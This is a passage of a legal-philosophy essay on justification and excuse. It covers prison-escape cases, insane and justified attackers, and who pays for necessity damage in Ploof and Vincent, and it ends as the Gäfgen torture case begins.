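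He also leaves out that a decent guard would stop the women and put them somewhere the group can't reach them. Once a guard offers this, they no longer need to escape, even if they had been justified in running a minute earlier. But if a guard plans to send them straight back to the group, it is hard to believe that she acts rightly in stopping them just because their defence is an excuse. A guard's right to stop them seems to depend at least partly on whether she will protect them.

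The *Lovercamp* court spoke several times of excusing the felony, but it also asked whether escape was "the only viable and reasonable choice available", which sounds more like a justification. In an earlier California case, *Richards* (1969), the court had treated the defence as a justification and found that escape was a greater harm than the threatened sexual assault. The *Lovercamp* judges thought that weighing harms in this way drew attention away from the choices open to the prisoner. The choice of theory made a practical difference in these cases, because the prisoner in *Richards* lost on the balance of harms and Lovercamp won a new trial.

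The ban on force against prison staff fits Fletcher's classification, since a prisoner with a full right to leave could presumably push past a guard who wrongly blocked her way. But the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a privilege, which means only that a person has no duty to refrain from an act, from a claim, which puts a duty on someone else. The ban fits equally well if Lovercamp had a privilege to leave but no claim that the guards let her go. In that case, her escape could be justified even though the guards could still stop it, and Fletcher's inference would fail.

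### People who help

On 5 November 1986 Ronald McIntosh landed a helicopter on the athletic field of the federal prison at Pleasanton, California, and flew off with his girlfriend, Samantha Lopez, who was a prisoner there. He had taken the helicopter from its pilot at gunpoint. McIntosh was himself an escaped prisoner, because eight days earlier officials had let him travel alone to another prison and he never arrived. Federal authorities caught them ten days after the helicopter escape. Lopez said that she had found evidence of missing money while working in the prison's business office, and that officials had then threatened her life.

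In *United States v. Lopez* (1987), prosecutors charged Lopez with escape and McIntosh with helping her, among other crimes. Judge Lynch of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether McIntosh could be guilty of helping if the jury accepted Lopez's defence. Nobody can be guilty of aiding a crime unless someone has committed one. A sane getaway driver can be guilty of aiding an insane bank robber, because the robbery is still a crime even though the robber is excused. If Lopez's escape was justified, however, it was not a crime, so McIntosh could not be guilty of aiding it.

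Lynch found that courts had "hopelessly blurred" duress and necessity in escape cases. Duress did not quite fit because nobody had ordered Lopez to escape, and necessity did not quite fit because the threat traditionally had to come from natural forces. He chose necessity because Lopez claimed that she had made the correct choice, not that fear had overwhelmed her. He classed her defence as a justification and ruled that if the jury acquitted her on that ground, it must also acquit McIntosh of helping her to escape.

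Lynch therefore reached the opposite classification from Fletcher. Fletcher started from what guards may do, while Lynch first classified the prisoner's claim and used the result to decide her helper's position, without discussing the guards. On the traditional rule, his classification would mean that guards who knew the facts had no right to stop the helicopter, which few people would accept. Hohfeld's distinction again offers a way to avoid this result, since a helper may share the prisoner's privilege to leave while the guards remain free to stop them.

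McIntosh could also plead necessity on his own account, as someone saving another person from death or serious injury. Lynch noted that duress generally covers only threats to the defendant or to family members. The German excuse also covers threats to other people close to the defendant. Under either rule, most people who rescue strangers would have no defence if they could plead only an excuse.

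The jury rejected the whole story and convicted both defendants on every charge. In *United States v. Samantha D. Lopez Ronald J. McIntosh* (1989), the Ninth Circuit found a mistake in the jury instructions about McIntosh. The trial court had made his defence depend on whether Lopez tried to surrender once she was safe. All three appeal judges agreed that he should answer only for what he did, so the jury should have considered whether he kept helping her after she was safe. Two of them thought the mistake made no difference, and his conviction stood.

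California law is unsettled on whether a prisoner may escape to protect someone else. The state's standard jury instruction on necessity covers threats to other people, but its instruction on escape does not. In *People v. Sarnie* (2025), decided by the California Court of Appeal, a man had left a work-furlough facility in San Diego, where inmates serve their sentences while holding ordinary jobs. He said he had heard his son crying on the telephone and believed that drug users were endangering the boy. His evidence was too weak either way, so the court did not decide whether the escape defence could ever cover a threat to a third party. The question would be much easier if the *Lovercamp* defence were clearly a justification, because a justification is open to anyone who knows the facts.

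### An attacker who is insane

In a 1973 article, *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor*, Fletcher imagined that you are in a lift with a companion who suddenly attacks you with a knife. The companion is psychotic and not to blame for the attack. You can't get out, and you can save yourself only by killing him.

Nearly everyone thinks you may defend yourself against an insane attacker. The usual legal explanation, which Fletcher gives in *Justification*, is that self-defence is available against any unlawful attack, and an insane person's attack is unlawful even though he is excused. His insanity is a reason not to punish him, but self-defence is not punishment. Fletcher and Chiesa (2009) similarly argue in *Self-Defense and the Psychotic Aggressor* that an attacker in a street confrontation loses the protection he would have at a trial, where he could plead insanity or duress.

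That explains how lawyers reach the result, but it doesn't quite explain why your life should count for more than his when neither of you is to blame. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that fault is irrelevant. In her view, he is about to violate your right not to be killed, and his innocence does not give him a right to kill you, while you are not threatening any right of his until he attacks.

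The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees. He holds that a person is liable to defensive killing, meaning that killing him does not wrong him, only if he is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. The man in the lift is not responsible for anything, so on McMahan's account you can't appeal to his liability and must find some other reason to prefer your life to his. This may be too demanding for a criminal court, which could hardly convict you for defending yourself. But McMahan's account reflects the fact that killing this man is sadder and more doubtful than killing a murderer, which Thomson's view leaves out.

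An intermediate position would permit the defence but limit the force. Fletcher opposed this in 1973. According to Blustein's reply, Fletcher criticised English and American law for neglecting psychotic attackers and preferred the German and Soviet approach, which treated them exactly like sane ones. That approach is based on the defender's autonomy and does not require proportionality. Another reply, *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor: Another View*, explains that the proportionality requirement limits how much harm society will accept to protect an interest from unlawful attack. The harm to the attacker need not equal the harm he threatens, but it must be reasonably related to it.

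Fletcher's opponents can draw a good argument from his encyclopedia entry, where he says that an attacker's interests count for less because of his wrongdoing and culpability, and that how much less depends on how responsible we think he is. Even minor interests of the defender might permit deadly force against a fully responsible attacker. It seems to follow that an insane attacker's interests should count for more. Sangero's *In Defense of Self-Defence in Criminal Law; and on Killing in Self-Defence* supports a similar conclusion. It bases self-defence on the victim's autonomy, the attacker's guilt and the protection of the legal order, so if the attacker is not guilty, only the other two grounds for force remain.

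If the man in the lift wants only to snatch your watch, or will do no more than bruise your arm, you may push him away, but killing him would be wrong, more clearly so than killing a sane robber. If the lift doors are open, you should leave, even in places where the law lets people stand their ground against ordinary attackers. German courts have since moved in this direction, and generally expect someone attacked by a child or an obviously insane person to get out of the way if possible and to put up with minor harm. But when the attacker is about to kill you and you have no way out, it would be unreasonable to require you to die because he is blameless.

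### A bomber with a good reason

The insane attacker has an excuse, but someone whose justified act will kill you is a harder test for the traditional rule. Westen's villagers, who shot at a plane on a humanitarian mission, did not know that its next run would kill them. Philosophers usually discuss a version in which the victims do know. In that version, a pilot fighting a just war is about to bomb a munitions factory. The raid will save hundreds of innocent lives but kill five villagers who live next to the factory. The villagers know this, have done nothing wrong, and have an anti-aircraft gun.

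If the raid is justified and nobody may resist a justified act, the villagers must let the pilot kill them. McMahan, who discusses such raids in *Killing in War* (2009), accepts part of this reasoning. He argues that a person who acts with an adequate justification is not liable to be killed, because liability comes from responsibility for wrongful harm, and the pilot's raid is not wrongful. The villagers therefore can't defend shooting him as they could defend shooting a murderer. Shooting him would also stop him from saving the others. It is very difficult to see how McMahan's principles could permit the villagers to shoot him.

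Uwe Steinhoff, one of his main critics, denies that justification protects the pilot in this way. The villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right not to be killed. The pilot will infringe that right, however good his reasons, so they may resist. They disagree about whether threatening to infringe someone's right is enough to make a person open to defensive force, or whether the infringement must also be wrongful. Jonathan Quong takes a different approach, arguing that people may give special weight to their own lives when an innocent person threatens them. If that permission extends to the pilot's case, the villagers could shoot without having to show that their deaths would be worse than those of the people the raid would save.

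The critics seem to be right about the villagers. Most people think morality cannot require five innocent people to stand still while a stranger kills them for the benefit of other strangers. The same rule would have forbidden Parker to push away the knife in Dudley's boat if the killing was justified. But on Quong's argument, a gunner in the next valley who is in no danger and knows nobody in the village probably should not shoot, because he has no life of his own to favour and every death counts equally for him. The villagers' permission is therefore personal. In the traditional table, that is the mark of an excuse, even though the villagers would be claiming that they may fire, not admitting a wrong.

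Edwards's answer about the bomb thief has a similar limit. He argued that every reason to remove the bomb is also a reason not to stop its removal. This is true for a bystander with nothing at stake, but the villagers have a reason to stay alive, which the reasons for the raid don't necessarily defeat.

If the pilot may bomb and the villagers may shoot, two people in conflict can both be justified. Schopp calls the view that they cannot the incompatibility thesis and attributes it to Fletcher. Husak rejects it. The strongest support for Husak's position is that two people can have conflicting permissions without contradiction. In an example of H. L. A. Hart's, two people walking along a road both see a ten-dollar bill. Each may pick it up, and neither has a duty to let the other have it. There would be a contradiction only if each had a claim that the other stand aside. Fletcher reaches the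 incompatibility thesis by treating justified conduct as right in a strong sense that includes such a claim.

Fletcher's reason is practical. In Schopp's account, he wants the law to guide people away from violent confrontation, which it can't do if it permits both sides to fight. This concern is serious in a street brawl, and it gives the law good reason to be slow to allow such conflicts. It is weaker for the villagers, because a statute is unlikely to calm them. Husak's position still has a drawback. Once the villagers open fire, the pilot may want to destroy their gun, and a law that permits both sides to act gives them no useful guidance about who should stop.

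The conflict between Lovercamp and a guard is much less troubling, because the law can permit a prisoner to run and a guard to chase her, as long as it forbids the prisoner to fight. The California judges' conditions do almost exactly this.

### Whether courts need the distinction

Gabriel Chin, an American law professor, thinks that courts can manage without any of these classifications. In *Unjustified*, Chin (2009) observes that justification and excuse lead to the same verdict, and that no general rule of procedure applies to only one of them. Scholars who favour using the distinction in court have argued that it would let courts tell the public whether an acquitted person did the right thing. Chin replies that an acquittal can't show this. Where the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, a jury that thinks the defendant is probably a murderer still has to acquit.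 An acquittal is also proper when six jurors believe an alibi and the other six think that no crime took place.

A more detailed verdict would not be a simple remedy. A verdict of "not guilty because of self-defence" would have to distinguish between defendants who were under attack, those who reasonably but mistakenly believed they were, and those whose story the prosecution merely failed to disprove. Chin asks who would pay for the extra hearings and whether anyone could appeal against a verdict of excuse. He adds that prosecutors tend to drop the clearest cases of innocence, so trials are a poor source of examples of good conduct.

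*Lovercamp* largely supports him. The judges ordered a new trial without deciding whether the defence was a justification or an excuse. Guards could learn what to do the next time from the specific conditions on the defence, especially the ban on force and the duty to report, but not from an acquittal. Later practice has been just as loose with the labels. Lynch called necessity a justification in order to decide McIntosh's case, yet the Ninth Circuit's current model instruction calls it an excuse in its title, *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*.

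Chin is less convincing about people who help. He cites *Lopez* among several decisions that made a helper's liability depend on whether the main actor was justified, and calls the rule misleading. He would look instead at the helper's own conduct and state of mind. One of his examples is *People v. Williams* (1977), in which a man attacked someone without provocation and asked his sister to kill the victim. A court acquitted the sister because she seemed to be lawfully defending her brother, but he was still guilty of murder. This result is just, but Fletcher and Robinson would reach it too. They would say the sister was only excused, because she was mistaken about who was the aggressor, and an excuse does not protect a helper who knows the truth, as her brother did.

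Chin says that what matters is whether the events, as the helper believed them to be, amounted to a crime. This test works well when the helper has made a mistake, but it doesn't settle the case of a friend who knows everything about the threats against Lovercamp and drives her away from the prison. The friend's beliefs are all true, so a court still has to decide whether an escape from a threatened rape is a crime that other people may not assist. Lynch answered that question by classifying the defence.

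Chin says even less about resistance. His section on third parties is almost entirely about helpers, and he addresses resistance mainly in a footnote quoting Westen's view that an excuse does not determine whether the victim may resist. Westen may be right, and the villagers suggest the same about justification. But a guard who uses force on Lovercamp may be charged with assault, and the guard's guilt can depend on whether she was entitled to stop the escape. If she fully understood the situation, her state of mind can't settle that question.

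The Model Penal Code illustrates both sides of the argument. *Justification versus Excuse* reports that the Code's drafters doubted they could draw sensible lines between the two kinds of defence. But they still had to say when people may defend themselves. The Code permits defence against "unlawful force", which it defines to include force for which the attacker has a defence such as duress, youth or lack of mental capacity, so long as the defence is one "not amounting to a privilege to use the force". The drafters thus drew much the same line under another name, because without it nobody could say whether the passenger in the lift was allowed to fight back. They needed the line only for that purpose, however, and did not have to sort every defence in the Code. Courts can likewise decide what a guard or a helper may do without first settling what kind of defence the prisoner has.

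### How much force

Anyone permitted to resist may use only reasonable and necessary force. For Fletcher's guards, in a hayfield a few yards from the fence, that probably meant taking two frightened women by the arm. The villagers should not shoot if they can reach a shelter in time or warn the pilot off. The same limits apply to a dock owner who turns a ship away in a storm, and to a protester who obstructs an AI firm because of the danger it creates.

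They also apply to people who help. Lynch at first refused to let McIntosh plead necessity to the charges of air piracy and using a gun, because McIntosh had not explained why he could not have rescued Lopez without committing those crimes. At the trial, McIntosh showed that he had no valid pilot's licence and so could not have rented a helicopter to fly himself, and that extra security around the prison had made it impossible to cut the fence. The prosecutors could not suggest a lawful alternative when the judge asked for one, and he let the jury consider the defence on every charge. A rescuer therefore has to show that each crime was necessary, not just that there was a good reason for the rescue.

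Force can be necessary to stop an escape and still be disproportionate. The only way to stop the helicopter at Pleasanton may have been to shoot at it. The Los Angeles Times' *Fugitive Flies Copter Into Prison Yard, Frees Woman* reported that the armed guards outside the yard held their fire for fear of hitting bystanders. The warden gave another reason: "We could have a pilot with a gun to his head." On the traditional rule, a pilot who flew into the prison under duress would be merely excused, and the guards could use force to stop him. But he would also be blameless, and shooting him down would have been far out of proportion to the aim of keeping one prisoner in custody.

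## Who pays when a ship damages a dock to survive a storm

On 13 November 1904, a storm caught a man named Ploof on Lake Champlain in a sloop with his wife and two children. He tied up at an island dock owned by Putnam, but Putnam's servant untied the sloop, and the wind drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. Putnam argued that Ploof would have no case even if all this were true, so the Supreme Court of Vermont ruled on the allegations before any trial. Munson (1908), in *Ploof v. Putnam*, wrote for the court that Ploof could sue. Necessity had long allowed people to enter other people's land. For example, a traveller may cross the adjoining field to get around a blocked road, and someone fleeing an attacker may cut through a stranger's property. If a storm forced Ploof to use the dock, Putnam had no right to turn him away.

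This is the traditional rule about resistance, and it is easier to accept here than in the case of the villagers with the anti-aircraft gun, because Putnam had only a dock to protect. The traditional view also holds that if Ploof was justified in mooring, he would have owed Putnam nothing for any damage to the dock. The Vermont judges did not need to consider this claim, because nobody alleged that the sloop had damaged anything, but judges in Minnesota had to consider it fifteen months later.

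The steamship *Reynolds* came to Duluth on 27 November 1905 to unload at a dock owned by R. C. Vincent and a partner. When the crew finished unloading at ten that night, the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour and getting stronger. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up rather than cast off and let it drift, and whenever a line chafed or broke they replaced it, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

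In the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent et al. v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the majority agreed with the shipping company that its crew had not been careless. The ship was properly moored, nobody could have foreseen such a violent storm, and staying at the dock was "prudent seamanship". The company still had to pay because the crew had "deliberately and by their direct efforts" held the ship where it would damage the dock, saving the ship at the dock owner's expense. The majority compared the company to a starving man who may be free of moral guilt for taking food but ought to pay for it when he can. They added that if Ploof's sloop had stayed and damaged Putnam's dock, Ploof would have had to pay too.

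Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an inevitable accident because a careful captain had been lawfully at the dock when an extraordinary storm broke. They also attacked the majority's emphasis on the ropes. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, reports that they took the majority to accept that the company would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held. It does seem odd for a captain with worn ropes to owe $500 and one with sound ropes to owe nothing when both chose to stay, but that is as good a reason to charge both as to charge neither.

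Christie sides with the dissenters and cites an English case they could have used. In *River Wear Commissioners v Adamson* (1877), a ship ran aground while trying to reach a dock in a storm. Rescuers took the crew off, and the rising tide then drove the empty ship against the dock, doing more than £2,800 of damage. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable without negligence. But the Minnesota majority could have accepted this result, because nobody was holding that ship against the dock. They said the company would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the *Reynolds* and thrown it against the dock.

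### What the two decisions do together

Suppose a captain owns a ship worth $20,000. It will sink if anyone casts it off, and it will do $500 of damage to the dock if it stays. If the dock's owner were free to refuse, he could charge the captain almost $20,000 for the night. Under *Ploof*, he cannot do this, because he must pay for the loss if he casts the ship off. *Ploof* alone would leave him $500 worse off for a stranger's benefit, but under *Vincent* the captain must pay him the $500. The owner then has no financial reason to turn the ship away, and the captain is still $19,500 better off than if the ship had sunk.

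An owner in this position has what *12 Gerald Gaus contra David Schmidtz* (2020) calls a "liability right", which means that other people can use his property without his consent but must compensate him. The philosopher David Schmidtz thinks that ownership without the right to exclude is hardly ownership at all, and he compares property to a tree with that right as its trunk. The dock's owner loses the right to exclude only during the storm, and only against people who badly need the dock.

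The traditional table is therefore wrong about at least some justified acts. The captain's employer could be made to pay for the damage to the dock without anyone thinking that the captain of the *Reynolds* did wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have explained this liability in several ways, and their explanations lead to different results in cases with different facts.

### A right that someone may infringe

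The philosopher Joel Feinberg published the best-known example in 1978. A blizzard traps a backpacker in the mountains, and he finds a locked, empty cabin. He breaks in, stays three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker was justified and also owed the owner compensation.

Feinberg explained how both can be true with a distinction that Christie traces to Judith Jarvis Thomson. On her account, a person infringes a right whenever he does something that someone had a right that he not do. He violates the right only if he also acts wrongly or unjustly. The hiker infringed the owner's right to the furniture but did not violate it. He owes compensation for the infringement, and if he goes home and never pays, he then violates the right. By the same reasoning, our captain owes $500.

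The advantage of this account is that it identifies who is owed something. The reasons against burning furniture may survive the emergency, as Campbell and Gardner would say, but a surviving reason might justify only regret. A right belongs to someone, and whoever infringes it owes that person something. Chapman, introducing a volume on compensatory justice, describes a similar view held by Loren Lomasky, who thinks that people may infringe rights to prevent a death or another catastrophe, but that doing so creates a moral imbalance which only compensation can correct.

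Some philosophers deny that the hiker infringed any right. On their view, which Shafer-Landau discusses, the owner's right to exclude people from the cabin always contained an exception for such emergencies. Feinberg objected that nobody has ever stated all the exceptions to even one right, so on this view we would hardly know what rights we have. Thomson objected that rights that include all their exceptions can't explain why an act is permissible, because we would have to know whether it was permissible before we could write the exceptions. Phillip Montague asked how the hiker's act could have any moral significance if it infringed no rights.

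Thomson's objection is the strongest, but it can also be made against her own side. We are surer that the hiker should pay than that he infringed a right, and much of our evidence that he infringed one is that he should pay. Someone who prefers built-in exceptions could also include the payment in the right, so that the owner has a right that people either stay out or, in an emergency, come in and pay, which is the liability right again. The two sides would then agree about what the hiker may do and what he owes, and disagree only about how to describe the right.

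Christie, however, thinks nobody has to pay for property destroyed to save a human life, and he finds the opposite view morally doubtful when the person who needed saving did not cause the danger. He also relies on legal authority, and the oldest case that Munson cites in *Ploof* on destroying property to save lives supports him. In *Mouse's Case*, a storm threatened to sink a barge carrying forty-seven passengers, and one of them threw another's casket overboard to lighten it. The court held that he owed nothing. The casket's owner could sue the ferryman for overloading the barge, but if the storm alone caused the danger, everyone had to bear his own loss.

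But *Mouse's Case* differs from the hiker's. The casket's weight helped sink the barge, whereas the furniture did nothing to cause the blizzard. The casket's owner was also on the barge, so throwing it out helped save him too, while the cabin owner gained nothing from the fire. If the hiker is a wealthy man who has burned a poor family's beds, it is hard to see why the family should bear the whole cost of his rescue. Christie is more convincing about smaller debts. The Minnesota judges mentioned their own 1907 decision that a farmer could be liable for sending a sick cattle buyer out into a freezing night. They suggested that if the farmer had let him stay, the buyer would have owed him for the lodging and the doctor. Christie accepts that the buyer would owe for medicine but doubts that anyone should have to pay for shelter on a very cold night.

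Feinberg's account can also make the wrong person liable for compensation. According to Christie, Feinberg suggested that if an attacker uses a child as a shield and the person under attack unavoidably kills the child in self-defence, that person should pay compensation for the death. The child's right not to be killed was infringed, but the attacker created the situation, so he is the obvious person to pay if he can be made to.

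### Profit at another's expense

The Minnesota judges also said that the company had "availed itself" of the dock to preserve more valuable property. This suggests a simpler explanation. The company saved its $20,000 ship by doing $500 of damage to someone else's dock, and it should not keep what it gained at the dock owner's expense.

This explanation doesn't by itself determine how much the shipowner should pay. He gained $20,000, but the court awarded only the dock owners' loss. Charging him the whole gain would bring back the hold-up that *Ploof* prevents, because the dock owners would receive as much as if they could name their price during the storm. The sensible version of the explanation limits the payment to the dock owners' loss, on the ground that this is the part of the gain that came from them.

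Suppose, though, that the ship batters the dock all night and sinks at its mooring anyway. The dock's owner has still lost $500, and the captain has gained nothing. The captain owes nothing if the reason for paying was his profit, but he owes as much as before if the reason was that he infringed a right. It seems fairer that he should pay, because he used the dock for his own purposes, and the failure of his plan is no reason to pass the cost on to the owner.

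The two explanations also give different answers when someone other than the captain saves the ship. Suppose a stranger on the shore ties it up while the captain is away. The stranger infringed the dock owner's right, but the captain benefited. Most people would want the captain to pay, which the idea of profit explains better. Who pays also matters for rescue in general, because a passer-by will be slower to break a cabin window for a freezing hiker if he must pay for the glass himself.

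### The cost of the captain's choice

Economists would put the cost on whoever is best placed to weigh the risks. A case brief, *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, applies this argument to the *Reynolds*: the crew could judge the trade-off better than the dock's owners could, so the shipping company should pay.

A captain can't be sure that the ship will sink if he casts off. If the chance is q, casting off costs him an average of $20,000 times q, while staying does $500 of damage. Staying is therefore cheaper overall only if q is more than 2.5 per cent. A captain who has to pay for the dock will cast off when the chance is lower than that, but one who never has to pay will stay however small the danger.

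The dissenters could answer that they would still have made a careless captain pay. If a court treats staying as careless when the chance is below 2.5 per cent, the captain again has a reason to cast off. But the court must then estimate the chance years later from witnesses who disagree. At the trial over the *Reynolds*, one witness said the worst outcome would have been ending up on a soft, muddy bank. Making the captain pay in every case leaves the estimate to the captain, who has to decide whether to stay.

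The argument also assumes that the two sides can't settle the matter in advance, but the *Reynolds* was at the dock on business, so they could have. If a storm like this does $500 of damage once in every thousand visits, the expected damage is fifty cents a visit, and a dock owner who bears that risk can charge fifty cents more than one who doesn't. Calabresi, a pioneer of the economic study of accidents, argued that the outcome of *Vincent* therefore made no difference to efficiency or to the welfare of the parties. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the case itself. His argument doesn't apply to a family blown onto a private island, because they never negotiated a fee.

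### The German rule

Section 904 of the German Civil Code gives the same result as *Ploof* and *Vincent*. An owner can't prohibit someone from interfering with his property if this is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is "disproportionately great" compared with the damage to the owner (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). The owner may then require compensation.

The first sentence requires more than the common law does. Sussmann's *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation* describes the common-law defence as covering harm done to prevent a "substantially equal or greater harm". Saving a $20,000 ship by doing $500 of damage easily passes both tests. If the damage to the dock were $15,000, the captain would still prevent more harm than he caused, but a German court would probably find the difference too small and let the dock owner refuse.

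Section 228 of the code, as given in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), sets an easier test for property that is itself the danger. A person may damage or destroy a thing that threatens him if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. If part of the dock had broken loose and was about to punch a hole in the ship, the captain could probably destroy it even if it was worth $15,000. The passenger who threw the casket off the barge was closer to the captain's position in this example than to the hiker's.

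Section 904 does not specify who must compensate the dock owner. When the captain ties up his own ship, he is the only candidate. When a stranger does it for him, basing liability on infringement would make the stranger pay, while basing it on profit would make the captain pay.

The same Code also requires people to tolerate a burden in return for payment outside emergencies. An owner whose land has no access to a road can require the neighbours to let him cross theirs, and he must pay them at regular intervals. If a customary local use of land sends smoke or noise next door and nobody can reasonably prevent it, the neighbour may have to put up with it but can claim money when it goes beyond what he should have to bear. In both cases, the person imposing the burden has done nothing wrong and pays for as long as it lasts.

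### Risks that only one side imposes

Fletcher (1972) proposed a general account of when people should pay for accidents in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, published years before his main book on criminal law. The account applies to the captain, and it does not depend on whether he profited or whose right he infringed. Fletcher thought judges had two incompatible ways of deciding tort cases, which concern civil wrongs for which the victim can sue. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he described one as Kantian and the other as utilitarian.

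The utilitarian approach, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, compares the costs and benefits of a risk. If the benefits are greater, the risk is justified and the victim recovers nothing. In the nineteenth century this approach protected streetcar companies whose cars occasionally jumped the tracks and lumber companies whose floating logs flooded farms. It would also protect our captain, who did $500 of damage to save $20,000. Fletcher asks why streetcar passengers and the lumber industry should prosper at the expense of innocent people. The same question arises for AI firms whose work endangers people who never agreed to it.

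His own approach, the paradigm of reciprocity, starts from the idea that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so none of them can complain about the ordinary risks of driving. A pilot endangers people on the ground who do not endanger him, so if his plane falls on a house he must pay, however carefully he flew. If two planes collide, a pilot is liable only if he flew negligently and so added to the risk they shared. A victim has a right to compensation when the defendant exposed him to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any that the victim imposed in return.

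Fletcher applied this test to *Vincent*. The ship endangered the dock in a way the dock did not endanger the ship, so the shipowner pays. If two sailors had tied their boats to a single buoy in rough weather, each would have put the other at risk, and the owner of whichever boat suffered $500 of damage would bear the loss. Fletcher admitted in a footnote that the case was "not entirely apt", because shipowners and dock owners do business with one another. He therefore treated the shipowner as someone who never had to bargain with dock owners, which makes the *Reynolds* more like Ploof's sloop.

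On this theory, the social value of a risk may be a good reason not to forbid the activity, but it is no defence to a claim for compensation. Fletcher wanted the law to protect individuals by "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities". The captain may stay at the dock and the airline may fly, but both must pay for the damage they cause.

When a defendant claims an excuse, the court must ask whether it is fair to make him pay, even though the victim has shown that he suffered from an unequal risk. Fletcher's example is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), in which a gunman threatened a cab driver and the driver jumped out of the moving cab in a street crowded with pedestrians. Fletcher thought the risk was plainly unjustified, because it endangered more people than it protected. But nobody could fairly expect the driver to stay in the cab with a gun pointed at him,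 so he was excused from paying. Ignorance can also be an excuse. When blasting frightened the mother mink on a Utah farm into killing 230 of their young, the blasting company escaped liability because nobody could have anticipated the minks' reaction.

Contrary to the usual assumption about compensation, under Fletcher's theory the captain must pay although he was right to stay, and the cab driver owes nothing although he was wrong to jump. If a gunman forced the captain to ram the dock, the captain would owe nothing for the same $500 of damage. Gardner thought a self-respecting defendant would rather be justified than excused, but under Fletcher's theory a defendant who cared only about money would prefer to be excused.

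Fletcher did not deny that a justification is normally a stronger claim than an excuse. In the same article he wrote that if a risk is justified in the utilitarian sense, the victim could hardly have a claim, because the defendant had a right to run it. An excuse leaves the victim's right intact. The pedestrians near the cab keep a right to compensation, though they can't enforce it against the driver, and Fletcher suggested that this right might give them priority in a public insurance scheme. His reversal of the usual assumption therefore depends on rejecting the utility of a risk as the test of who pays for the harm. A judge who uses that test reaches the traditional answer for justified acts.

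The table shows what the captain owes under each rule when nothing excuses him. The last column covers the case where the ship had a real chance of surviving at the dock but sank there.

| Rule | $500 damage, ship saved | $15,000 damage, ship saved | $500 damage, ship sinks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincent* majority | $500 | $15,000 | Unclear, because he did not preserve the ship |
| *Vincent* dissent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
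| Infringed right | $500 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Profit at another's expense | $500 | $15,000 | Nothing |
| Cost on the person who chose | $500 | $15,000 | $500 |
| German section 904 | $500 | The owner could probably refuse the mooring | $500 |
| Fletcher's reciprocity | $500 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Reasonableness | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Reciprocity is harder to apply than the table suggests. Fletcher admitted that he had no precise way to decide when two risks are of the same kind. The case of neighbors who keep a dog and a cat seems easy, but he was unsure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man playing baseball in the street and another hunting quail in the woods. Comparing risks also doesn't show who could more easily have avoided the accident or who benefited from the activity. A dock owner, for example, makes his living from ships and could be said to have accepted the risk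 of storm damage.

The hiker's case is a more serious difficulty. Fletcher says that compulsion excuses people in every kind of case where compensation is the main issue, including cases of intentional harm. Nobody could fairly expect a man to freeze to death outside an empty cabin, so the hiker has as good an excuse as the cab driver and should owe nothing for the furniture. Ploof, with his children aboard, would owe nothing for Putnam's dock either. The captain of the *Reynolds* would have to pay because, as Christie points out, the judgment contains no sign that anyone on board was in danger. On this view, the people in greatest need owe nothing, yet nearly everyone expects the hiker to pay.

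The hiker profited from the owner's food and furniture by using them to stay alive, whereas the cab driver made no use of the pedestrians, who were simply in the way. An excuse can explain why the freezing hiker broke in, but not why he should keep the value of what he took once he is safe and able to pay. Hurd's *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, a critical tribute to Fletcher's article, also considers unequal risk together with unjust enrichment. Courts probably need the idea of unjust enrichment for people who take another's property and the idea of unequal risk for people who only endanger it.

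### When the person who does the harm is insane

The common law makes insane people pay for the harm they do. The judges in *Weaver v. Ward* (1616) remarked that if a "lunatick" hurts someone, he must answer for it, though they would have excused a man whose hand somebody else had seized and used to strike a third person. This rule is awkward for Fletcher, because he calls insanity an excuse, and on his theory an excuse should free the defendant from paying.

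He answers that the law may refuse to recognise an excuse, but that the victim has a claim because he suffered from a risk he did not impose in return, not because the law refused the excuse. Insanity would have blocked that claim, so when courts reject insanity as an excuse, the claim stands. He adds that courts sometimes treat immaturity the same way when a teenager is driving.

This makes the rule consistent with his theory, but it doesn't justify the rule. Fletcher says only that there may be "a variety of reasons" for rejecting particular excuses. If it is unfair to make the cab driver pay because he had so little choice, it should be at least as unfair to make a psychotic man pay. The cab driver acted and did not have to pay, so an insane attacker's liability can't be explained just by the fact that he acted, unlike the man in *Weaver* whose hand somebody seized.

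Suppose the captain, in a psychotic episode, rams the dock and does $500 of damage. He gained nothing, so profit is no reason to charge him, and making him pay will not lead him to weigh the risks better next time. The infringement of a right is a better reason, because the dock's owner had a right that nobody ram his dock, whether the captain was prudent, frightened or mad. This explains why both the sane captain who was right to stay and the insane one who was not to blame should pay. The cab driver is then the hard case, because the people he endangered also had rights. A court that lets him off has to explain why they should bear the losses from his escape when a dock owner need not bear those caused by an insane captain.

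## How to condemn an official who threatened torture to save a child

The shipping company could pay for the dock in Duluth without anyone thinking worse of its captain. A criminal court can't convict a defendant so neutrally, because by convicting him it publicly declares that he did wrong.

On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler into his flat and suffocated him. He hid the body under a jetty at a pond an hour's drive away and demanded a million euros from the boy's parents, promising they would see their son again. Police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him at the airport on 30 September. He told them that two other men were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

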